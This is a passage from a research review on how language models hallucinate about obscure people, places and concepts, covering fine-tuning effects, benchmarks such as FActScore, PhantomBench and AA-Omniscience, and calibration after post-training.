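Even so, the model was less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about those who were. Its top prediction had a lower probability on average, and the rest of the probability was more spread out. Gradually enlarging the population did not significantly change this. The model's probabilities therefore contain a usable warning sign that doesn't appear in its answers.

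How usable it is remains unclear, because Zucchet and colleagues compare averages and don't report how many individual errors a cut-off would catch. Two groups can have different averages and still overlap a lot. People who appear only once or twice in the training data may also be harder to distinguish from familiar people than those who never appear.

### Errors rise with the share of facts seen once

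Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem's central link by varying how often training facts repeat. They began with real films instead of invented people. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The model was a bigram model, which predicts each item only from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate stayed below the share of facts that appeared once because miscalibration also rose, which the theorem allows for.

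They then kept the singleton share fixed and counted 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, twice. This halved the rate of false statements in some cases, and the effect was largest where singletons were most common. When they doubled nearly all the examples, the benefit disappeared because the proportions were almost the same as before.

Miao and Kearns used invented biographies only for a second set of tests, in which they fine-tuned four existing models. With T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. The same step made two GPT-2 models worse. Repeating examples at the start of training helped those models, but reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%. Most current assistants share GPT-2's basic design rather than T5's, so the smaller reduction is probably the better guide to how they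 would respond.

These rates also come from free writing, in which the subject is left to the model. Repetition makes it more likely to write about the repeated facts, which it has learned well. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small to complete a fact about a named person, its error rate dipped slightly after the repetition and then levelled off, whereas under ordinary training it kept falling slowly. The technique seems to change which facts the model writes about more than how accurately it recalls them, so it would do little to reduce errors for someone who asks about a particular obscure person.

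### Does fine-tuning on new facts teach a model to invent?

Developers often fine-tune models on answers written by people, which may include facts that were absent from the model's pretraining data. Several researchers had suspected that this teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on one Google model, PaLM 2-S, using questions about real facts from the database Wikidata. They asked the model each question many times, varying the example questions that came before it, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly.

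The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm. If it continued until the model had learned all of them, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When a model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end of training.

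Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results when half of the training questions were unknown. The results are given as shares of all test questions and are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Answers to unknown questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
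| Correct answer | To the end | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | To the end | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but some right answers were lost too. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on unknown facts probably teaches a habit of answering without a basis, partly because the damage spread to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. But the main damage they measured was to facts the model used to know, and forgetting could explain that just as well.

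Later experiments point to forgetting as the more likely explanation. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data only partly reduced the loss. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared, but rarely, in its earlier training did no such damage and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%.

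Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of training examples also affects accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on four types of fact about invented people. When every example of one type, such as a person's university, concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on familiar facts of that type fell by more than half, and accuracy on real Wikidata questions also dropped. Keeping some familiar examples of the same type reduced the loss, and adding a few near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

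*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the competing explanations. It first reproduced the effect in newer models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. Without new facts in the fine-tuning data, it finished at 96%.

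They then taught the model between 1,000 and 1 million invented places and the countries they belong to. Some of the places had names like "Bergadena", a cross between Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had only codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 percentage points, but learning the codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 places, the loss shrank as the names became less city-like, from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and then 2.1 for pure codes.

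The codes should have done similar damage if the model were running out of space. They should also have done so if the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, since it had no basis for either kind of answer. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones stored under similar names. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can lead the model to put Milan there too.

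This test does not rule out one version of the habit explanation, in which a model learns to guess only about things that look like cities. Training on codes would then not bring out the habit. Consistent with this, Dang and colleagues found that errors spread most easily between questions with similar wording. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to answer questions about people it never learned about.

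The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned nearly as many new facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta used a simpler method for Llama 3, matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew from pretraining.

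## Tests on real people and other thinly documented subjects

Researchers who test released models on real people rarely know exactly how often the training data mentions each person, as they do with invented people, so they use rougher measures of obscurity.

### Measuring how obscure a subject is

The closest substitute is the number of training documents that mention the subject. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted these documents in 2023 with software that links the names in a pretraining corpus to the people and things they refer to. They matched the counts to questions from two existing quizzes, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Counting requires access to the training text, which the developers of most leading models keep private, so other researchers usually choose an easier measure.

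| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | How many documents mention the subject | Whether any of them states the fact in question |
| Wikipedia page views | How many people read the subject's article | Subjects without an article, and everything written elsewhere |
| Wikidata statements | How many facts a public database holds about the subject | Whether anyone has written about the subject in ordinary prose |
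| Perplexity of the name | How improbable the name is according to a language model | Obscure people with common names |

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, calculated several such measures for the same subjects and concluded that the measures are not interchangeable. The correlation between page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias was 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so an earthquake can be obscure by one count and well known by the other. Wikidata lists more than 426,000 rivers, but fewer than one in ten has an English Wikipedia article. Braslavski and colleagues assume the rest were imported in bulk from a gazetteer.

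All these tests also leave out the most obscure subjects, because researchers need some reference text to check answers against. Braslavski and colleagues dropped every subject whose article Wikipedia's editors had marked as too short, and other groups set a minimum article length or required at least one usable web page. Most private individuals would not meet these requirements, so the results below probably understate how often models are wrong about ordinary people.

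Obscure subjects are also more likely to share a name with something else. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, a book published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. A model may make an error like this by confusing two subjects, even if it has learned something about both.

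### Early tests with short questions

Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered more accurately when more training documents were relevant to the question. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) reports that Kandpal's team observed a causal effect as well as a correlation. In the same year as Kandpal's study, Alex Mallen and colleagues reached a similar result with PopQA, about 14,000 questions they generated from Wikidata and ranked by page views.

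Sun and colleagues separated wrong answers from abstentions more carefully. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academics and general subjects, and told models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. They sorted the subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity, so the groups are very unequal in size. Measured by votes on the film database IMDb, 99.9% of titles fall in the least popular group. The first two rows below are their results for GPT-4, and the rest are calculated from those two.

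| GPT-4 in 2023 | Popular | Middle | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Unsure or no answer | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 39% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-4 gave fewer right answers about rare subjects than about popular ones, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it answered "unsure" more often. Whether it was less reliable on rare subjects depends on which questions are counted. When it gave an answer other than "unsure", the answer was wrong 46% of the time for rare subjects, compared with 37% for popular ones. But among the questions it didn't answer correctly, it was only half as likely to give a wrong answer if the subject was rare. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, right answers fell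 from 16.2% on popular subjects to 6.1% on rare ones, while wrong answers rose from 30.3% to 38.6%.

The decline was not always gradual. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of questions about the most popular films and 55.0% about the middle group, but only 10.9% about the rare group. For books, it did slightly better on the middle group than on the popular one. Even among the top tenth of the popular subjects, its accuracy was only 46%.

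### Checking a whole biography

People often ask a model to tell them about someone, and the reply contains dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides a way to score such a reply. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into atomic claims, which are short statements that someone can check separately.
2. A search program finds passages about each claim in a reference source such as Wikipedia.
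3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.

The score is the fraction of a reply's claims that are supported. Toroghi and colleagues give the example of a reply stating that Lee Hyori is a Korean singer who released *It's Hyorish* in 1990. The reply contains four claims: she is Korean, she is a singer, she sang *It's Hyorish*, and it came out in 1990. Only the date is wrong, so the reply scores 3/4.

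The original test asked for biographies of people with different levels of popularity. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to subjects that people ask chatbots about. They extracted 7,919 names from one million conversations between users and chatbots, and asked 15 models for a paragraph about each, which produced 118,785 texts. They checked the claims in these texts against web pages from a Google search, because 52% of the subjects had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

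All eight models in the comparison did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Models that could not search the web also did worse as names became rarer, as measured by perplexity. People were among the hardest kinds of subject. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, 85% of claims about geography were supported, but only 59% of claims about people were. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94% and 88%.

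Even when sources support nearly all of a model's claims, most of its texts can contain an unsupported one. Zhao and colleagues compared five of the models on the 5,891 subjects that all five wrote about. The sources supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims, but only 39.7% of its texts had no unsupported claims. A typical text had about 27 claims. If errors fell on claims independently, only about 26% of texts would be free of them, so the errors must cluster in some texts.

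However, when Zhao and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand, they found that 19% to 27% of the claims marked as unsupported were not mistakes, because either the search had missed the relevant passage or the checking model had misread it. Other features of the method inflate scores. It gives credit for trivial claims, such as "the University of Cambridge is a university", and leaves out subjects on which a model abstains. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest overall score partly because it declined to write about more than a quarter of the subjects.

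Four of the 15 models searched the web before answering. When Zhao and colleagues retested these with searching switched off, three made more errors, while Sonar-Large, from the search company Perplexity, made fewer. To find out why searching did not help more, the researchers examined 119 unsupported claims by two Cohere models. In 44% of cases, the system had found the right page but the model had not followed it faithfully. The search had returned irrelevant material in only 4%, and most of the other cases involved mistakes by the checker or web pages that contradicted each other.

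These models are now several generations old, but the study is still useful for its choice of subjects, because a test limited to Wikipedia would have left out about half of what users asked about.

### GPT-5 on rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues applied the method to a more recent model. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, grouped by Wikipedia page views in 2024. They had GPT-5 and two small open models write about each of them, then checked the claims first against the subject's own Wikipedia article and then against that article plus others from a Wikipedia search. For rare subjects, they ran a third check that included articles linking to the subject's own. GPT-5 scored one to four percentage points lower on this check than on the one with search results. The table omits the third check and shows the share of GPT-5's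 claims that the articles supported in the first two.

| Subjects and evidence | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, own article only | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| Rare, own article only | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Well known, search results added | 66% | 76% | 67% |
| Rare, search results added | 53% | 62% | 59% |

GPT-5 did worse on rare subjects in every column, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the evidence used to check its claims. The gap is 14 to 25 percentage points with only the subject's own article, and 8 to 14 points with search results added. Articles on rare subjects tend to be short, so they leave many true claims unsupported. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, which the search results supported but the storm's own article did not.

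Adding search results to the checker's evidence lowered the score for well-known disasters from 88% to 76%, even though extra evidence should not make a supported claim unsupported. This probably happened because the checker compares each claim with only the five passages that match it best, and search results can displace better passages from the subject's own article. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how many of GPT-5's claims are false, although they support the conclusion that it makes more errors about rare subjects.

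A separate test of river lengths gives firmer evidence because it depends much less on how much an article covers. Braslavski and colleagues compared the lengths in the models' texts with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 kilometres for well-known rivers and 99 kilometres for obscure ones, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter. The Wikidata lengths are not fully reliable, since Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156.

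The length of GPT-5's answers was little help in spotting these errors. Its texts on well-known rivers contained about 30 claims on average, and those on rare rivers about 27. The models used a less varied vocabulary for rare rivers and disasters than for famous ones, which suggests that they filled the gaps with stock descriptions. A reader could notice this difference only by comparing many texts.

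In Chinese, the articles supported only 38% to 42% of GPT-5's claims, compared with 55% to 67% in English. Part of this difference comes from the checking. When Braslavski and colleagues translated an existing set of English claims and sources into Chinese, their checker's score was 7.8 points below the human judges' score. Chinese Wikipedia also has less material to check against.

### When the model can choose what to say

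A model can avoid some errors about obscure subjects by saying less. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested this in *Beyond Questions* more directly than RiDiC did. They asked the model to list everything it knew about a subject as short factual statements. They also told it to expect only five or ten facts for less popular subjects and to return an empty list if it did not know the subject.

The researchers measured precision, the share of the model's statements that the reference documents support, and recall, the share of the facts in those documents that the model listed. In June 2026 they compared 600 subjects, grouped by how many statements Wikidata has about each one.

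| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 followed the usual pattern of lower precision and recall on obscure subjects. GPT-5.4 also had lower recall on them, but its precision was slightly higher than on popular ones. A likely explanation is that it listed only its most reliable facts when it had little information, and added less reliable ones when it had more. If so, GPT-5's poor results on rare rivers may be partly due to the request for a full description, which discourages short answers. But the two tests used different models and subjects, so comparing them can't confirm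 this.

GPT-5.4's result warrants caution. The seven-point difference is only a little over two standard errors, with 500 statements sampled per group. Llama 4 Scout, the judge, was also one of the three models tested. The subjects were not very obscure, because each needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. The 20 web documents collected for each subject cover a smaller share of what people have written about famous subjects, so true statements about them could look unsupported.

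"Unsupported" can describe both statements that the reference documents contradict and statements that they neither support nor contradict. In a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 20 models, the documents contradicted only 7.0% of the models' statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 43.8%. The contradicted share ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Models' most frequent errors included dates and places of birth. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's year of birth as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the famous architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference contradicted both statements.

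Giordano and Razniewski also compared ten kinds of subject, and people had the lowest combined score for precision and recall in all three models tested. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other category. Its precision on people was still 69%, so the low score came mainly from missing facts. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes GPT-5.4 less likely to describe people. DeepSeek V3.2 answered more readily, but the documents supported only 29% of its statements about people, its lowest for any category.

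The correct answer for a subject that does not exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", was an empty list. GPT-5.4 instead made up facts for 22 of 100 invented subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

### One researcher marks his own biography

The scores above depend on whether a document happens to mention a fact. Monperrus avoided this problem in MonperrusBench by checking every claim about himself against his own memory. His results, published in February 2026, vary widely between models.

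| False statements in the biography | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 1 or 2 | 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 7 |
| 7 to 9 | 6 |
| 10 or more | 1 |

Monperrus sorts the inventions into four kinds: personal details, institutions, academic history and research contributions. Grok 4 listed photography as his hobby. Five models each made up a different name for a research group, with a plausible acronym such as SWIT for "Software Improvement Technology". He did his postdoctoral research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, but different models placed it at McGill, Inria, Gothenburg, Lille or Rennes. He wrote a program-repair tool called Astor, and Grok 3 credited him with "AstOrGen". DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, which his former students wrote without him.

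Gemini 3 Pro made several such errors in a single biography. It gave the wrong year for the doctorate, the wrong subject for the dissertation and the wrong place for the postdoctoral research, and it invented a research group. Each detail is believable, and together they would give a reader who doesn't know him a false account of his early career.

Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November and GPT-5.2 made none in December. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash made none, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro made four. A slightly different prompt might have changed the order, so these results are too little evidence to rank the models. They show, however, that a recent release can still invent details about a living researcher.

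A model that gives no biography makes no errors, so an error count of zero can be misleading. Qwen3-235B, which is missing from Martin Monperrus's table of results, replied that there was no widely recognised figure by his name. Monperrus accepts that this is true but calls it a different kind of failure. He also lists six of the thirteen error-free models among those that wrote in the first person, with phrases such as "I don't have", so some of them may have avoided mistakes partly by saying little. A fairer comparison would also count correct statements.

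Some of the report's numbers are inconsistent. The number of models is 29 in the abstract and 33 in the table, and GPT-4's error count is eight in the text and seven in the table. These differences are small, but one person did all the marking and nobody else can fully check it.

Monperrus also tested whether models could take over some of that work. He gave five models a list of the false statements he had already found and asked them to find those statements in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro, which had invented four details when it wrote about him, did best. It caught 88% of the known errors, and 99% of the statements it flagged were on the list for that biography. But matching text against a list is much easier than getting the facts right without one, and the method cannot catch a false statement that is not already on the list.

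### OpenAI's questions about people

Developers also run tests of this kind before they release a model. OpenAI's test, PersonQA, is a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, according to the company's *o3 and o4 mini system card*. The description does not specify how obscure the people are. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported in 2025 that o1 had a hallucination rate of 16% on this test, while the newer o3 and o4-mini had rates of 33% and 48%.

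OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card defines the PersonQA hallucination rate as the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly. AA-Omniscience instead divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The two definitions can rank the same models differently. A table that Puneet Anand compiled for the software vendor AIMon lists GPT-4.5 with 78% of PersonQA answers right and 19% wrong, and o4-mini with 36% right and 48% wrong. GPT-4.5 therefore has a much lower hallucination rate on OpenAI's measure. On the AA-Omniscience measure, its rate is about 86% and o4-mini's is 75%, because GPT-4.5 abstained on a smaller share of the questions it did not get right.

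OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, did no better than o4-mini. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s “Open” AI Models Drop After Six Years of Silence* reports hallucination rates of 49% to 53% for them, against 16% for o1. The o1 figure matches its PersonQA result, so these rates almost certainly come from that test.

In OpenAI's FActScore tests, seven models without web browsing had average hallucination rates of 3.7% to 37.7%. With browsing, five of the same models had rates of 1.0% to 5.7%. Web pages about the people in the test seem to have been easy to find, which would not be true of everyone. All of these models were more than a year old by December 2026, so current models may have different error rates.

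### Reasoning, law and medicine

Models can also reason badly when they lack facts. Toroghi and colleagues replaced the famous names in yes-or-no questions and true-or-false claims with obscure ones. For example, the question of whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art became whether someone in Victor Povzner's hometown could take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery. Povzner comes from Vaughan in Canada and the gallery is in Thailand, so the answer is still no.

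OpenAI's o1 answered 88% of the original questions correctly and 67% of the new ones. Tossing a coin would give 50%. It still gave an answer to 97% of the new questions, compared with 100% of the originals. When Toroghi and colleagues checked the steps behind its answers by hand, they found that the share of supported facts fell from 95% to 69%, and the share of answers with valid reasoning fell from 100% to 83%. Some of its correct answers therefore rested on false facts, which a reader checking only the final yes or no would have missed.

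Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because Toroghi and colleagues made some of the new questions harder. In the taxi example, the original question names the city, while the new one requires a model to first work out where Povzner comes from. The models tested are also old now. But the experiment shows that a strong reasoning model can apply common sense to facts it has made up.

Professional fields also include thinly documented subjects. Badhe and colleagues report that models may do well on bar exam questions and still frequently hallucinate about local statutes, lower-court procedural rules and rarely cited cases. Bar exams focus on principles that many textbooks explain, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle an obscure case in a county court.

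In the MIMIC-RD study, as summarised by Badhe and colleagues, open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. The models apparently could not connect this information with conditions that few documents describe. The figure counts missed diagnoses and does not measure how often a model confidently named the wrong disease. This distinction matters to doctors because a confident wrong diagnosis may end the search for the illness, while a response that the illness cannot be identified leaves the search open.

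## Tests of whether models say they do not know

If a model has read too little about a subject and cannot search, the best it can do is say that it doesn't know. This is awkward to test with real subjects, because a model that should have abstained may still guess correctly. Some researchers therefore ask about things that do not exist, such as an invented beetle. Any details the model gives about the beetle are false, so abstaining is the only right answer and researchers don't have to look up the facts.

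### Things that do not exist

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, invented 9,950 names. They made 8,000 by swapping words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names such as "Penapis lusitanica". For the other 1,950, which were names of businesses, events and products, two language models proposed names, a third combined them, and the researchers searched the web to check that nothing with the combined name existed. They then asked 13 models to describe the invented things and had Llama-3.1-70B, one of the 13, judge whether each reply treated the thing as real.

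The share of replies that treated a made-up name as real ranged from 7% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86% for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o at 42%. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the names made by swapping parts of real ones, but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. The swapped names may be harder because their parts are familiar. For example, many real species are called *lusitanica*, which means Portuguese. All 13 models date from 2024, so these rates describe older models.

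*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) applied the idea on a larger scale, with 62,411 invented concepts. These include technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and names of events, works and places, such as "Battle for Wagner". A program recombined pieces of real terms and names, then discarded any result that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. The researchers asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which a model did not abstain.

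Six small open models answered the full set, with rates from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The form of the question also had a large effect on the rates. The table shows rates for four models on samples of about 1,000 concepts each.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
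| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

When asked directly whether the invented concepts existed, gpt-oss-20b rejected nearly all of them, but it explained more than half when the question was worded as if they were real. People who look up an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means, so they are more likely to get an explanation of something that doesn't exist. Another test, BullshitBench, asks 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of them and GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computation, to about 35%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026).

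Larger and more specialised models were not reliably better on PhantomBench either. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. SaulLM-7B, a legal version of Mistral-7B, answered 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original. But MedGemma 4B, a medical model, answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for its general counterpart.

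Jung and Gonen tested whether models treat invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", like rare ones, because performance on invented concepts does not matter in itself. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of concepts, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with rates on rare concepts (those appearing no more than 15 times in the text collection) and 0.322 with rates on common concepts (those appearing at least 500 times). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, such as by admitting uncertainty or suggesting a typing error.

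A model that readily describes things that don't exist is therefore likely to answer readily about obscure things that do. The correlation doesn't show how often those answers are wrong, since a model can be right about a rare concept. The invented concepts also differ somewhat from real ones. Human raters found the invented names less specific than rare real names, and some invented terms have an obvious meaning. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real condition. A model that explained the term from its two parts would count as hallucinating.

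### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Tests that use invented concepts can't show whether a model abstains on the right questions, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses real questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. The questions are difficult, but not all concern low-data subjects. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

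The hallucination rate has changed a great deal since then, though not in the same way for every developer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the November 2025 figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and its *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives the April 2026 figures. The autumn 2026 rates come from Artificial Analysis. Its results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the rates for the two Gemini 4 models, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its October article on the release of Gemini 4 Carbon gives the rate for Claude Opus 5.5.

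| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5: 81% | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 86% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%, Gemini 4 Argon: 4% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |

The last row uses version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, so small differences from earlier rows mean little. Leaked questions don't seem to be a problem, since scores on the published questions and on those the firm keeps private differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

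The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly and never gives a partial answer. At a rate of 59%, it answers 59 of the other 100 wrongly and declines 41, so 59 of its 159 answers, or about 37%, are wrong. At a rate of 4%, 4 of its 104 answers, or about 4%, are wrong. If its accuracy were 80% and its rate 59%, about 13% of its answers would be wrong.

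A chatbot user sees only answers and refusals, so the share of given answers that are wrong is usually the more useful figure. The hallucination rate is better for comparing how models behave at the limits of their knowledge, because adding easy questions that every model gets right doesn't lower it.

Developers' own figures can differ greatly from independent ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model at its highest reasoning effort. The gap must come mainly from different questions, conditions or denominators, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's.

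### Three kinds of confidence

A model that does answer may still indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers use the word "confidence" for three different signals, and they can disagree about the same answer:

- The probability of the words is the number that the model computes for each word as it writes. Most chat products don't display it.
- A stated percentage is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model produces this number as text, like any other part of its answer, and nothing forces it to match the probability of the words.
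- Hedging is the use of phrases such as "I believe" or "records are unclear". It is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees without asking.

The probability a model gives the words of its answer can be a good guide to accuracy, including on obscure subjects, but this depends on the stage of training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested pretrained models on 22,267 factual questions, more than half of them from PopQA, the test built to include little-read subjects. The answers were right 96% to 97% of the time when the models gave their words an average probability of at least 95%. A 95% cut-off would have flagged nearly all of the errors, but also most of the right answers.

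The confidence percentages that models state are less dependable. In OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA tests, models gave a percentage with each answer. Higher percentages went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their accuracy. PhantomBench offers more recent, indirect evidence. Asking directly whether a term exists can help, since gpt-oss-20b then expressed doubt that was missing from most of its definitions. This helped much less with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still accepted 29% of invented names when asked directly.

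Another weakness of hedging is that a model may hedge one claim but not the next. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained on an invented concept. Of these, 23 then made specific claims about related things, and 11 of the 64 contained something false or made up. Readers may well trust the rest of a reply more after the model admits that it doesn't recognise a term. Softer wording can also completely hide a gap in the model's knowledge, as it mostly did in the Doctor Fry test.

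### What post-training does to calibration

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made the model less well calibrated. It measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after reinforcement learning, or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

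Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in open questions, where the model must produce a name or date. They compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions and counted wrong answers to whose words the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Such errors before | Such errors after | Wrong, as a share of all answers at 95% or more, before | The same share, after |
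|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After post-training, there were 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors. That increase overstates the loss of reliability, because post-training also moved many more right answers above 95%. The loss is still serious, as the last two columns show. Someone who trusted only the near-certain answers would have been wrong about one time in 30 before post-training, and between one time in nine and one time in four afterwards.

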